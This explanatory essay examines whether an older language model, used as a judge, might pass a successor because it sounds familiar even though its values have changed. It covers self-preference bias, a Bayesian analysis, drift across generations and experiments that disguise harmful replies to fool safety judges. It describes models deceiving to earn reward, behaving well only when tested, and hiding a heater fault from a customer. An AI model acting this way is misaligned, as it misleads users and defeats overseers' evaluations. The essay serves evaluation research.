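# Could a predecessor AI mistake a successor's familiar style for shared values?

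## How an older model judges a newer one, and the two ways it can go wrong

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually replace an earlier model (the predecessor) with a newer one (the successor) that has the same brand and much the same conversational manner. Before release, the developer has to check whether the successor behaves as intended, and other language models now do much of this work. Sometimes the predecessor is one of them. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes scores that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave to about 1,000 of the new model's conversations.

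The worry about this arrangement is that a predecessor might rate a successor highly for having a similar writing style, whether or not the successor has kept the predecessor's values.

### What a judge model does

A judge model is a language model used to score or compare another model's outputs. Its prompt contains a transcript (the record of a conversation or task) and a rubric (a written list of the qualities to look for, often with a description of what low and high scores mean). In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, ten models rated sets of story ingredients on four qualities from 1 to 7. For coherence, a 1 meant contradictions that no storytelling device could resolve, and a 7 meant parts that fit together without logical tension. Each judge returned four whole numbers and two or three sentences of justification.

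Researchers can also use rubrics of this kind to compare models with people. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) gave trained human raters and nine models the same six-part rubric. Model and human scores agreed moderately, with a rank correlation above 0.4 on helpfulness and completeness, two of the qualities on which the human raters agreed most among themselves. With a rubric about values, raters have to judge something harder to see than completeness.

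Models judge text in two main formats, and *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used both. In the first, the judge rates a single text, say from one to five. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could calculate a more precise score than the digit the judge printed. For example, a judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives a score of 4.4. In the second format, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one. Swapping the order of the texts reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

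Developers use existing models for this work because there are too many transcripts for people to read at a reasonable price. Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8's training alone sampled several hundred thousand. A predecessor is also attractive because its developer trained it towards nearly the same character, so its training should already cover what the successor is meant to be like.

### Style and values in one example

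Suppose a maker of electric heaters runs its customer support on a language model. The thermostat can stick in one batch, and the company has told the model to keep quiet about it. A customer who owns one of these heaters asks whether she can leave it on overnight.

Two candidate successors answer her in the predecessor's warm and careful voice, thanking her for checking and sympathising about the cold. The first tells her that thermostats in this batch can stick, and that she should unplug the heater before she goes to bed. The second says nothing false, but it leaves out this warning, which she needs. It tells her instead that every home is different, that it would rather not speculate about individual units, and that the manual is the best guide.

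Style is how a text says things: its length, layout, tone, phrasing and hedging, and the manner of the character behind it. The two replies share a style. Values here are a model's stable tendencies to choose some outcomes over others, especially when it has a reason to choose otherwise. In this case it has such a reason, because disclosure goes against an instruction from the company that deployed it. A single reply is weak evidence of a stable tendency, so a serious test would present each successor with many such customers. Rubrics can score this kind of conduct directly. For instance, one measure in Anthropic's audits covers failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important.

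Hedging is hard to classify as either style or values. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) describes a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. Human raters preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own. The disclaimer could be a verbal habit or a small act of candour. A hedge can also conceal something, as in the heater case. A workable test is to treat a hedge as style if it would not change what the reader does.

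A persona is the recognisable character that a model presents in conversation, and a single model can present many. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) used one-line instructions to turn one version of Llama 3.1 into a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and about twenty other characters. The helpful Assistant that most users meet by default is also a persona. It comes largely from the later stages of training, and a developer can carry it over from one model to the next.

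### Four combinations and two errors

A successor may keep the predecessor's style, its values, both, or neither. The heater example covers all four cases if we add a second pair of successors, this time with a curt manner.

| | Values kept | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same style** | Warm reply that discloses the fault. Passing it is correct. | Warm reply that hides the fault. Passing it is a false acceptance. |
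| **Different style** | Curt reply that discloses the fault. Failing it is a false rejection. | Curt reply that hides the fault. Failing it is correct. |

An older model can make a false acceptance, judging that values were kept when they changed, or a false rejection, judging that values changed when only the style did. After a false acceptance, the developer deploys a high-scoring model that hides faults from customers. After a false rejection, the developer loses time on a sound model and may also be tempted to train it until it sounds like its predecessor, which would raise the score without changing the values the score is meant to measure.

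A judge that looked only at style would still be right about warm replies that disclose and curt replies that hide, which are two of the four cells. A developer who tested it only on those two kinds of reply would find no errors. Testing it on warm evasions and curt disclosures would reveal the flaw, but someone usually has to construct those examples on purpose.

A bias in the scores causes either error only if it changes the decision based on them. Someone makes that decision by setting a pass mark or by comparing the successor's average with the predecessor's. If a familiar voice adds half a point on a seven-point scale, it changes the outcome only for successors within half a point of the threshold. Similarly, when a judge picks the better of two answers, a small bias can change the result only if the two are close.

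### Label, recognition and predictability

Discussions of AI judges that favour text from themselves or related models often fail to separate three causes. A judge may score a text higher because a label attributes it to the judge or a relative, because the judge recognises its source, or because the text is easy for the judge to predict. "Favour" and "recognise" are shorthand here for patterns in a judge's outputs. Panickssery and colleagues qualify the word "self" in the same way, and they point out that a model can prefer its own text without being able to identify it.

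Chae and colleagues isolated the effect of telling a model whose work it is judging. Each of ten models picked 20 ready-made sentences from a pool of 200 as the ingredients of a story, so the wording gave no clue to who had picked them. The models then scored selections of matched quality, labelled either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", and half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, whoever had made the selection, and the true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges favored selections labelled as their own, but they adjusted their scores differently. Claude Opus 4.7 added about 0.28 points under the "own" label and hardly changed its scores under the other, while GPT-5.5 left "own" selections alone and marked down the rest. In a repeat with research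 proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility, so the label does not simply make a judge more generous. Neither label named a related model, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge would treat the note "this is your successor".

Models vary widely in self-recognition, the ability to tell their own text from that of others without a label. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90%, and the trained models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports much weaker ability in models without such training. Most of the models it covers fell below a 90% baseline when asked whether a text was theirs, and they did little better than chance at naming which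 of ten models had written it. We therefore can't assume that a given judge recognises its own work.

A model may also recognise a character rather than a particular network. When G. asked the default Assistant whether it had written various summaries, it claimed the librarian's with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05, although the same model had produced both. If recognition follows the persona, a predecessor could mistake a successor's text for its own when the two share a persona. This is an inference from how one model treated its own characters; G. did not test successors.

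The last cause is predictability, or familiarity. A language model gives each token of a text (a word or piece of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. Researchers take the natural logarithm of each probability and average over the text. The result is always zero or below, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for judges from four model families of −0.69 on answers from their own family and −1.38 on answers from the others. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 1/2 and 1/4, since each halving lowers the average by about 0.69. Some papers instead give perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability, which is about 2 and 4 here and is lower for more familiar text.

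Wataoka and colleagues tested the influence of perplexity on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared pairs of answers. Most of the judges favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than the human raters did. When perplexity was equal, whether the judge had written the answer also made no visible difference for most of them. The answers carried no author labels. The analysis excluded GPT-4, which had the strongest preference for its own answers in the study, because its developer does not expose the necessary probabilities.

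A model can find text predictable without recognizing it as its own. G.'s model found famous passages, such as lines of Shakespeare, very easy to predict but denied having written them. Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity matters much in their setting, because judges without labels showed no reliable preference for their own selections after corrections for quality and for two judges that barely varied their scores. But every model had picked from the same 200 sentences, so the wording can hardly have been more predictable to one judge than to another, as a whole paragraph of prose can be. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a successor that writes like its predecessor.

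A high score for a related model can still be correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own output was justified, because that output was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges' votes for their own answers with their votes for another model's, to control for questions the judges could not answer themselves. Only 51% of the examples behind earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. A question about values can be easier to check if someone knows the relevant facts, such as whether the customer learned about the thermostat.

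A developer can remove the label by withholding the author's name, but the predecessor may still find the text predictable, and average predictability barely separates the two heater replies. Suppose that each reply runs to 150 tokens, and that 140 of them are courtesies the predecessor might have written itself, with an average score of −0.7. The replies differ only in the other ten. If the predecessor would have disclosed the fault, it may find the disclosing words more predictable, at −1 each, than the evasive ones, at −3. The average is then −0.72 for the honest reply and −0.85 for the evasive one. The change in values lowers the score slightly, but by the measure Awuni and colleagues used, both replies would still look like they came from the same model family. Their measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer, so in replies like these it might stop before the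 thermostat is mentioned.

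## Theory: when a familiar style is evidence of shared values

A successor's familiar style is evidence of shared values only if successors that keep their predecessor's values are more likely to keep its style than successors whose values have changed. If both groups are equally likely to keep it, even a close resemblance is no evidence of shared values.

### How much a style match should count

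Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

> odds of a value change after a style match = odds before it × (share of changed models that keep the style ÷ share of unchanged models that keep it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more a familiar style should reassure a judge.

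As an invented example, suppose a developer trains 1,000 successors and an important value changes in 100 of them. Of the other 900, 855 (95%) keep the predecessor's style. If 90% of the changed models keep it too, 945 successors sound familiar, and 90 of those have changed values. The chance that a familiar-sounding successor has changed values is then about 9.5%, barely below the 10% for all successors, so the style match is of little use. If only 30% of the changed models keep the style, the chance falls to about 3.4%.

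Suppose a judge treats a familiar style as near proof of shared values because it assumes that only 5% of models with changed values would keep that style. It would then estimate about a 0.6% chance that the successor's values have changed. If 90% of such models actually keep the style, that estimate is about 16 times too low.

| Share of changed models that keep the style | Chance of a value change if the style matches | Chance of a value change if the style differs |
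|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

The last column shows that the same wrong assumption also leads to false rejections. A judge that assumes 5% will estimate a 68% chance that values have changed whenever a successor has a new style, even if the real chance is 18%.

A judge also reads what the replies say, but trusting style too much can cancel the evidence in their content. Suppose that changed models hide the thermostat fault from 40% of customers and unchanged models hide it from 2%, whatever their style. Seeing one concealment multiplies the odds that the model has changed by 20, which raises a 10% chance to 69%. A familiar style should lower that only to 68%. A judge with the 5% assumption instead divides the odds by 19 when it sees the familiar style, which brings the chance back to about 10%.

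Large samples make it easy to count the same evidence more than once. A successor gets its style from one training process, so fifty familiar transcripts provide little more evidence about its values than one does. A judge that counted each transcript separately would lower its estimate of the chance of a change to about 0.7%, even if it used the correct figure of 90%.

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a familiar style should get as evidence of shared values, which depends mostly on how many of the models whose values have changed keep the old style. Language models don't work through this calculation when they score a transcript.

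### The case that style and values move together

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect that few of them do. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next words of an enormous body of text. To predict what someone will write on a web forum, it helps to model that person's goals and temperament as well as their writing style, so on this account the network learns to simulate whole characters. Post-training, in which developers reward good answers in conversation, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

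On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and training moves the model towards the sort of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues cite a result in which training on wording affected content. A model trained on archaic names for birds stated that the United States had 38 states, which was true only for part of the nineteenth century. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to other kinds, fits the same pattern.

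*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this some support. It studies directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In the model OLMo-3, these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished chat model. However, post-training suppressed some traits in the output without erasing their directions, so a trait can disappear from a model's text but remain in the network.

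A model's values also seem to change together to some extent. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI gave two models identical training for 95% of the computing budget. For the other 5%, one model was trained on health conversations and rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. That model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. But when the team compared a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. The strongest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. If one test of a model's values predicts another so poorly, I would not expect the model's tone to predict either much better.

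The persona view predicts that a model whose values have changed will usually sound different too, and that a model with the old voice and new values will be hard to produce. But it also allows style to change while values stay the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping a single persona. The person still responds to a given situation in the same way. So even if the persona view is right, a new style is a weak reason to reject a successor.

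### The case that they come apart

The opposing view is that developers train style and goals with different data and rewards, so either can change without the other. Sample conversations and ratings of tone shape a model's style. Much of what it learns about pursuing a goal comes from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as fixing software and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

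Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, describes how reinforcement learning could change a model's conduct in one setting only. Suppose a coding task rewards cheating. The reward pushes the model towards cheating, both in general and on similar tasks. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general push but leaves part of the narrow one. The model then behaves well in ordinary conversation, presumably in its ordinary voice, and cheats on difficult coding tasks. Betley offers no new experiments and calls the idea far from proven. A comment on Betley's piece quotes an August 2026 risk report, which found that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on many real cheats would deceive to earn reward, yet appeared aligned where nothing suggested grading.

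Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more generally that training favours whichever motivations lead to the behaviour it rewards. It calls this the behavioral selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists several motivations that would do equally well in training. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, behave well in order to gain power after release, or have a mix of habits such as flattering the user. These models would all behave alike during training, so if the rewarded behaviour includes a warm and careful voice, they would all learn it.

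This view predicts that a successor with new values will often keep the old voice, and that the change in values will show in particular situations more than in general tone. A judge could read a thousand transcripts and miss the change if none of them covered those situations.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. A judge could then learn about the character from its style, but not about the network's own goals. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. Their example is a model trained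 to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character's denial would be sincere, so a judge checking for a dishonest tone would not find one.

They also report an experiment in which the model showed a preference without using the assistant's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, written as if by a user, that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a dangerous one if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training gave the two outcomes nearly even odds.

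The disagreement matters less for successors than for language models in general. The persona view gives a reason to expect changed values to show in a model's style when the style is free to vary, but developers usually have reasons to constrain it.

### Why a familiar voice may be easy to keep

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer essay, says that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Customers can also demand continuity, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Users protested the loss of its personality, and OpenAI restored the model within days.

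If training for a consistent voice works equally well on changed and unchanged models, the likelihood ratio rises to 1 and a style match is no longer evidence of shared values. The same happens if the developer discards every candidate that sounds wrong before the judge sees any of them. It is unclear whether voice training also affects values. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training on personality data establishes a character more firmly than instructions do, but as of 2026 nobody knows the core trade-offs.

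A successor may also pick up the style from text that its predecessor wrote. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to predict the next word of published text, will recover the patterns in that text, whatever produced them. In principle, the successor would also recover the predecessor's choices, since the text contains them. But it sees far fewer examples of those choices than of the style, because almost every reply is courteous and few involve a conflict between a company's instructions and a customer's safety.

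Every kind of evidence weakens if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that if two hypotheses about a model's values predict the same observations in a test, no amount of that testing can separate them, because the likelihood ratio is 1. This applies to the content of the replies as well as their style. A changed model that expected to be judged might even keep the approved voice more reliably than an unchanged one. If the changed model kept it 99% of the time and the unchanged one 95%, a familiar style would slightly raise the probability of a change, from 10% to 10.4%. Tests remain useful, as Santos-Grueiro stresses, because they can catch bad behaviour that occurs during them.

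### How small changes add up over generations

If each accepted successor judges the next one, mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the judges accept models on style alone, and 90% of changed models keep the style, as in the first row of the table. Each accepted model then has a 9.5% chance of a changed value. If the risk is the same and independent in each generation, the chance of accepting at least one changed model in five generations is about 39%. Judges that assumed only 5% of changed models keep the style would estimate that chance at about 3%.

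Gradual change is harder to catch. Suppose the first model warns 98 of 100 heater customers about the fault, and each judge accepts a successor that warns at most three fewer customers than the judge would.

| Generation | Customers warned, out of 100 | Gap from its judge | Gap from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 98 | – | – |
| 1st successor | 95 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd successor | 92 | 3 | 6 |
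| 5th successor | 83 | 3 | 15 |
| 10th successor | 68 | 3 | 30 |

Every judge applies the rule correctly, yet the number of customers left without a warning rises from 2 in 100 with the first model to 32 in 100 with the tenth successor. If the judges had measured the same tolerance from the first model, they would have rejected the second successor.

The total depends on whether the changes go in the same direction. If each generation moved up or down at random by three points, the typical gap after ten generations would be about 9.5 points, because many of the steps would cancel out. Real model families show some of both patterns. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive releases of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, and 47.5% of the moves were declines, so scores did not generally fall. But truthfulness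 scores fell by an average of 3.1 points per step, about the size of the step in the table. These are benchmark scores, which may change for reasons unrelated to values.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes a fixed but biased judge from "evaluator drift", in which the criteria for judging updates change. A predecessor that overrates its own style is a biased judge. In a chain of successors, the criteria also drift, because a model that warns only 83 customers uses 83 as the norm when it judges the next model.

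A chain can also go wrong when the test is fixed and no model is deceptive. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a series of programs and a test that counts only answers given within a time limit. The first program solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly to score anything. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 20 to 10. Each successor could likewise seem more familiar than the last while warning fewer customers. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for models that improve themselves, measures drift from the initial model instead of the preceding one, which would catch the heater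 chain early.

A judge's preferences can also become part of the next model's training. *Value dynamics* describes an experiment with two small models that had learned, for example, to favour risky gambles. In each round, a model wrote six answers to a prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. Its values moved towards those of the kept answers. The difference between the kept answers and the whole set was roughly the spread of values among the answers multiplied by the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. With a spread of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2, the kept answers would score about 0.06 higher than the whole set on a scale from 0 to 1.

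By this formula, a judge that attended only to style would shift values steadily only if style and values were correlated among the candidates. Without that correlation, it would neither cause a steady shift nor counteract one from another source. The runs were short and covered only risk preference and the models' descriptions of their own coding habits.

Whether a long chain must decay is disputed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a stock. Safety work replenishes it, and it decays as the gap widens between what an AI system can optimise and what people can verify. The paper assumes this decay rather than measuring it, and compares AI checking AI to making photocopies of photocopies. *Value drift threat models* argues similarly that only the properties preserved at every hand-over survive. If so, a house style that a developer enforces with every release could outlast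 a value that nobody checks.

The more hopeful view is that good successors would correct the errors. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about delegating safety work to AI systems, its author compares the process to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push. In the heater example, suppose each generation loses three points, but its judge first closes half of the existing gap from the first model. The gap then levels off at six points instead of reaching 30. This only works if the judge has some record of how the first model behaved. A judge that compares successors with itself won't find that gap, and neither will one that relies on style. Critics in the same discussion add that training against a detected fault may remove the visible sign of the fault without fixing it.

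The evidence for a natural resting point is mixed. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which models repeatedly revised their own prompts. In 22 of them, the model dropped at least one core group of value words, such as those for honesty or safety. But all five models that the researchers could check stayed closer to the values they had named before any revision than to those of any other model. These results measure vocabulary, and a model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt while its conduct changes.

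A more capable model won't necessarily correct a weaker model's drift either. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task. But when they took over partway through from a weaker model that had drifted, and could see its record, they often continued the drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this.

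## Experiments that change only the style and watch the verdict

Researchers can measure how much style affects a judge by changing how a text sounds, keeping what it says, and seeing whether the verdict changes. As early as 2023, Wu and Aji found that language models rated fluent but factually wrong answers above correct ones. Later experiments with newer judges and better controls show large differences between judges.

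### Harmful replies with a respectable introduction

The experiment closest to a judgement of values tests judgements of whether a model complied with a harmful request. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, collected 600 replies to such requests from four older chat models. Half supplied the harmful material and half refused. The researchers then added a fixed passage, which they call a wrapper, before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. Six of their nine wrappers make a harmful reply sound responsible, and the other three make a refusal sound dangerous.

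Eight judges labelled the replies safe or unsafe. One was a simple keyword rule, included for comparison. The other seven were six language models, with GPT-4o-mini counted twice because it was run with two different rubrics.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly labeled replies that the judge gets wrong once a wrapper is added. The judge first labels the original replies, and the researchers set aside any that it gets wrong. It then labels the remaining replies again with a wrapper. With the first rubric, GPT-4o-mini correctly called 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. One wrapper puts a token refusal ("I can't help with that") before the unchanged harmful text. With this wrapper, GPT-4o-mini mistakenly called 58 of the 291 replies safe, a flip rate of 19.9%.

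A judge may also change its verdict when it scores the same text again. The researchers therefore had judges score identical inputs three times and counted how often each judge's verdict changed. A flip rate means little unless it is clearly above this baseline.

| Judge | Flips after a token refusal (%) | Flips after a "university course" preface (%) | Disagreement with itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
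| GPT-4o-mini, first rubric | 19.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The wrappers hardly changed most judges' verdicts. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model built to classify unsafe text, no wrapper flipped more than 1.2% of verdicts, which is less than the model's disagreement with itself. Some wrappers made Claude Haiku 4.5 more accurate. When a disclaimer came first, Haiku caught ten harmful replies that it had missed without one, and it missed no new ones. DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts were too inconsistent to support any conclusion.

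The two vulnerable judges had different weak points. A preface presenting the material as part of a university course flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge reliable with one style will be reliable with others. Taking the majority of three verdicts helped little, reducing GPT-4o-mini's flip rate after the token refusal only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

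The most damaging wrappers arguably change more than style. Opening a reply with "I can't help with that" adds a claim, even if the rest of the text contradicts it, and so does presenting the reply as course material. Zhou and colleagues therefore report these wrappers separately from those that change only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising last paragraph. In the heater example, thanking the customer for checking would change only the tone, while "I've looked through the safety notices for your model" would add a claim.

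Wrappers that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other language model's. Wrappers that added claims flipped 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4. The most effective tone-only wrapper, a short reflection on the ethics of the request, flipped 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, but it also moved some verdicts the other way, and the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant.

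So a warm or careful tone did little harm by itself, but claims about the reply's own good conduct did more. The two may be hard to separate in a real assistant, because a persona trained to be open and caring may often say things like "I want to be straightforward with you", which is both a habit of speech and a claim about the reply.

The choice of rubric made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini's first rubric already included instructions to judge content rather than tone, and to count a reply as unsafe if it begins by refusing and then supplies the details. The model still failed on a fifth of such replies. The instructions in a second, shorter rubric were to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether specific, actionable harmful content was present. With that rubric, the flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

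This result is encouraging because a developer can rewrite a rubric in an afternoon, but it comes from comparing only two rubrics on one model. Small changes in wording can have large effects for no obvious reason. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one Claude Sonnet judge received 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the variation across the tested models came from rewordings that kept the same structure and framing. The content-only rubric may have succeeded partly because of its particular wording, so a developer would need to test its own version.

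Two people checked a sample of 100 flips and confirmed that 90 were the judge's mistakes. The other ten came from errors in the original dataset. The general-purpose judges were all small or mid-range models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

A wrapper also leaves the reply's own sentences unchanged, whereas a successor's style runs through all of them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this by having a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But when the harmful replies became stories, the share missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench benchmark's judge, from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, and from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3 missed 2%, down from 4%, although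 it also flagged a few more harmless replies. With only 50 harmful replies, each one counts for two percentage points, but the largest increase still amounts to 12 extra misses. Bullet points hardly affected any of the judges.

### Judges that weigh style against correctness

A safety judge answers one narrow question. A judge that gives an overall preference must also weigh qualities against each other, and it can give style too much weight even if it detects every error.

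Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues studied this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) using Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They asked each judge for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models tested, the correlation between style scores and overall scores averaged 0.999 over four judges, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety.

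These correlations don't prove that style drove the verdicts. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so those scores couldn't explain much of the difference between the models. Also, a judge that gives both an overall preference and a style verdict on the same answer may give a high style score to whatever it prefers for other reasons.

Their second experiment is more direct because it changed the answers themselves. The researchers took the top-scoring model's answers and damaged them in one way at a time. In one version, they changed an important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in a sarcastic, irritating tone, with instructions not to change the facts. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

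| Change to the answers | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because sarcasm affects every sentence, while an answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly right. Many people would also dislike an assistant that sneered at them. But a change in values can closely resemble the wrong-fact condition. The evasive heater reply differs from the honest one in a sentence or two, and a judge that took off only 13% for them might well pass it.

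The same paper introduces SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests with known answers, about 152,000 questions in total. Feuer and colleagues used it to compare models before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to produce the kind of answer raters choose. One model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, but its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Two other models also gained on Arena-Hard and lost knowledge, while their safety scores rose by less than one point. Each pair resembles a predecessor and its successor, and the judge's score was a poor guide to how safety and knowledge had changed between them.

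The judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. A more recent benchmark, SciStyleBench, varies style and substance separately in research proposals. Ji, Li and colleagues built it for *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) by taking 600 ideas from machine-learning papers and having DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions change only the style, such as by making the text wordier, grander or more confident. Others remove the supporting substance, introduce a logical flaw or add useful detail, to test whether the judge notices real changes in content. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the style-only versions and found that about 93% had kept the original substance.

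Across four general-purpose judges, changing the style moved the score by an average of 0.57 points compared with a plain paraphrase. This measure counts rises and falls alike and includes some of the judges' ordinary inconsistency, so it is not a bonus for good style. Scores for clarity, which presentation should affect, moved the most.

The results are more worrying when style and substance conflict. When the weaker version of an idea had the more persuasive language, the judges scored the stronger, plainer version higher only 55% of the time on average. The judges varied widely. With no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B scored the stronger version higher 94% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 75%, Qwen3.5-27B 63% and Llama-3.1-8B 1%. The smallest of the four models did best, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will be a better judge.

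A judge can also seem unaffected by style because it doesn't respond to content either. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review scientific papers, hardly changed its scores with style when given literature from the field, but it also never scored the stronger idea higher. A developer who tested only for sensitivity to style would rate this judge highly, even though it would be useless for detecting a change in values.

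Telling a judge to watch out for style had mixed results. With this instruction, Qwen3.5-4B's success rate in the direct contests fell from 90% to 77%, averaged over all background settings, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 63% to 85% when it had no background literature. Ji and colleagues had more success with a small additional model that identified the style of each text for the judge, raising the average for the four judges from 55% to 90%.

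### Length, layout and tone

The best-known complaint about AI judges is that they prefer long answers, which was true of older ones. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had ranked and made the worse answer longer. This overturned 66% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 11% of those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released about two years later. In a separate test, they made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less assertive, which overturned 35% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts and 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these changes may be random, as the researchers didn't measure how often each judge changed its verdict when given the same pair again.

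Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did measure this, including in five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They sent each original pair of answers to the judge twice, then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they altered the style. For example, if 12% of verdicts change with a new tone and 2% change on repetition, the tone accounts for about 10 points.

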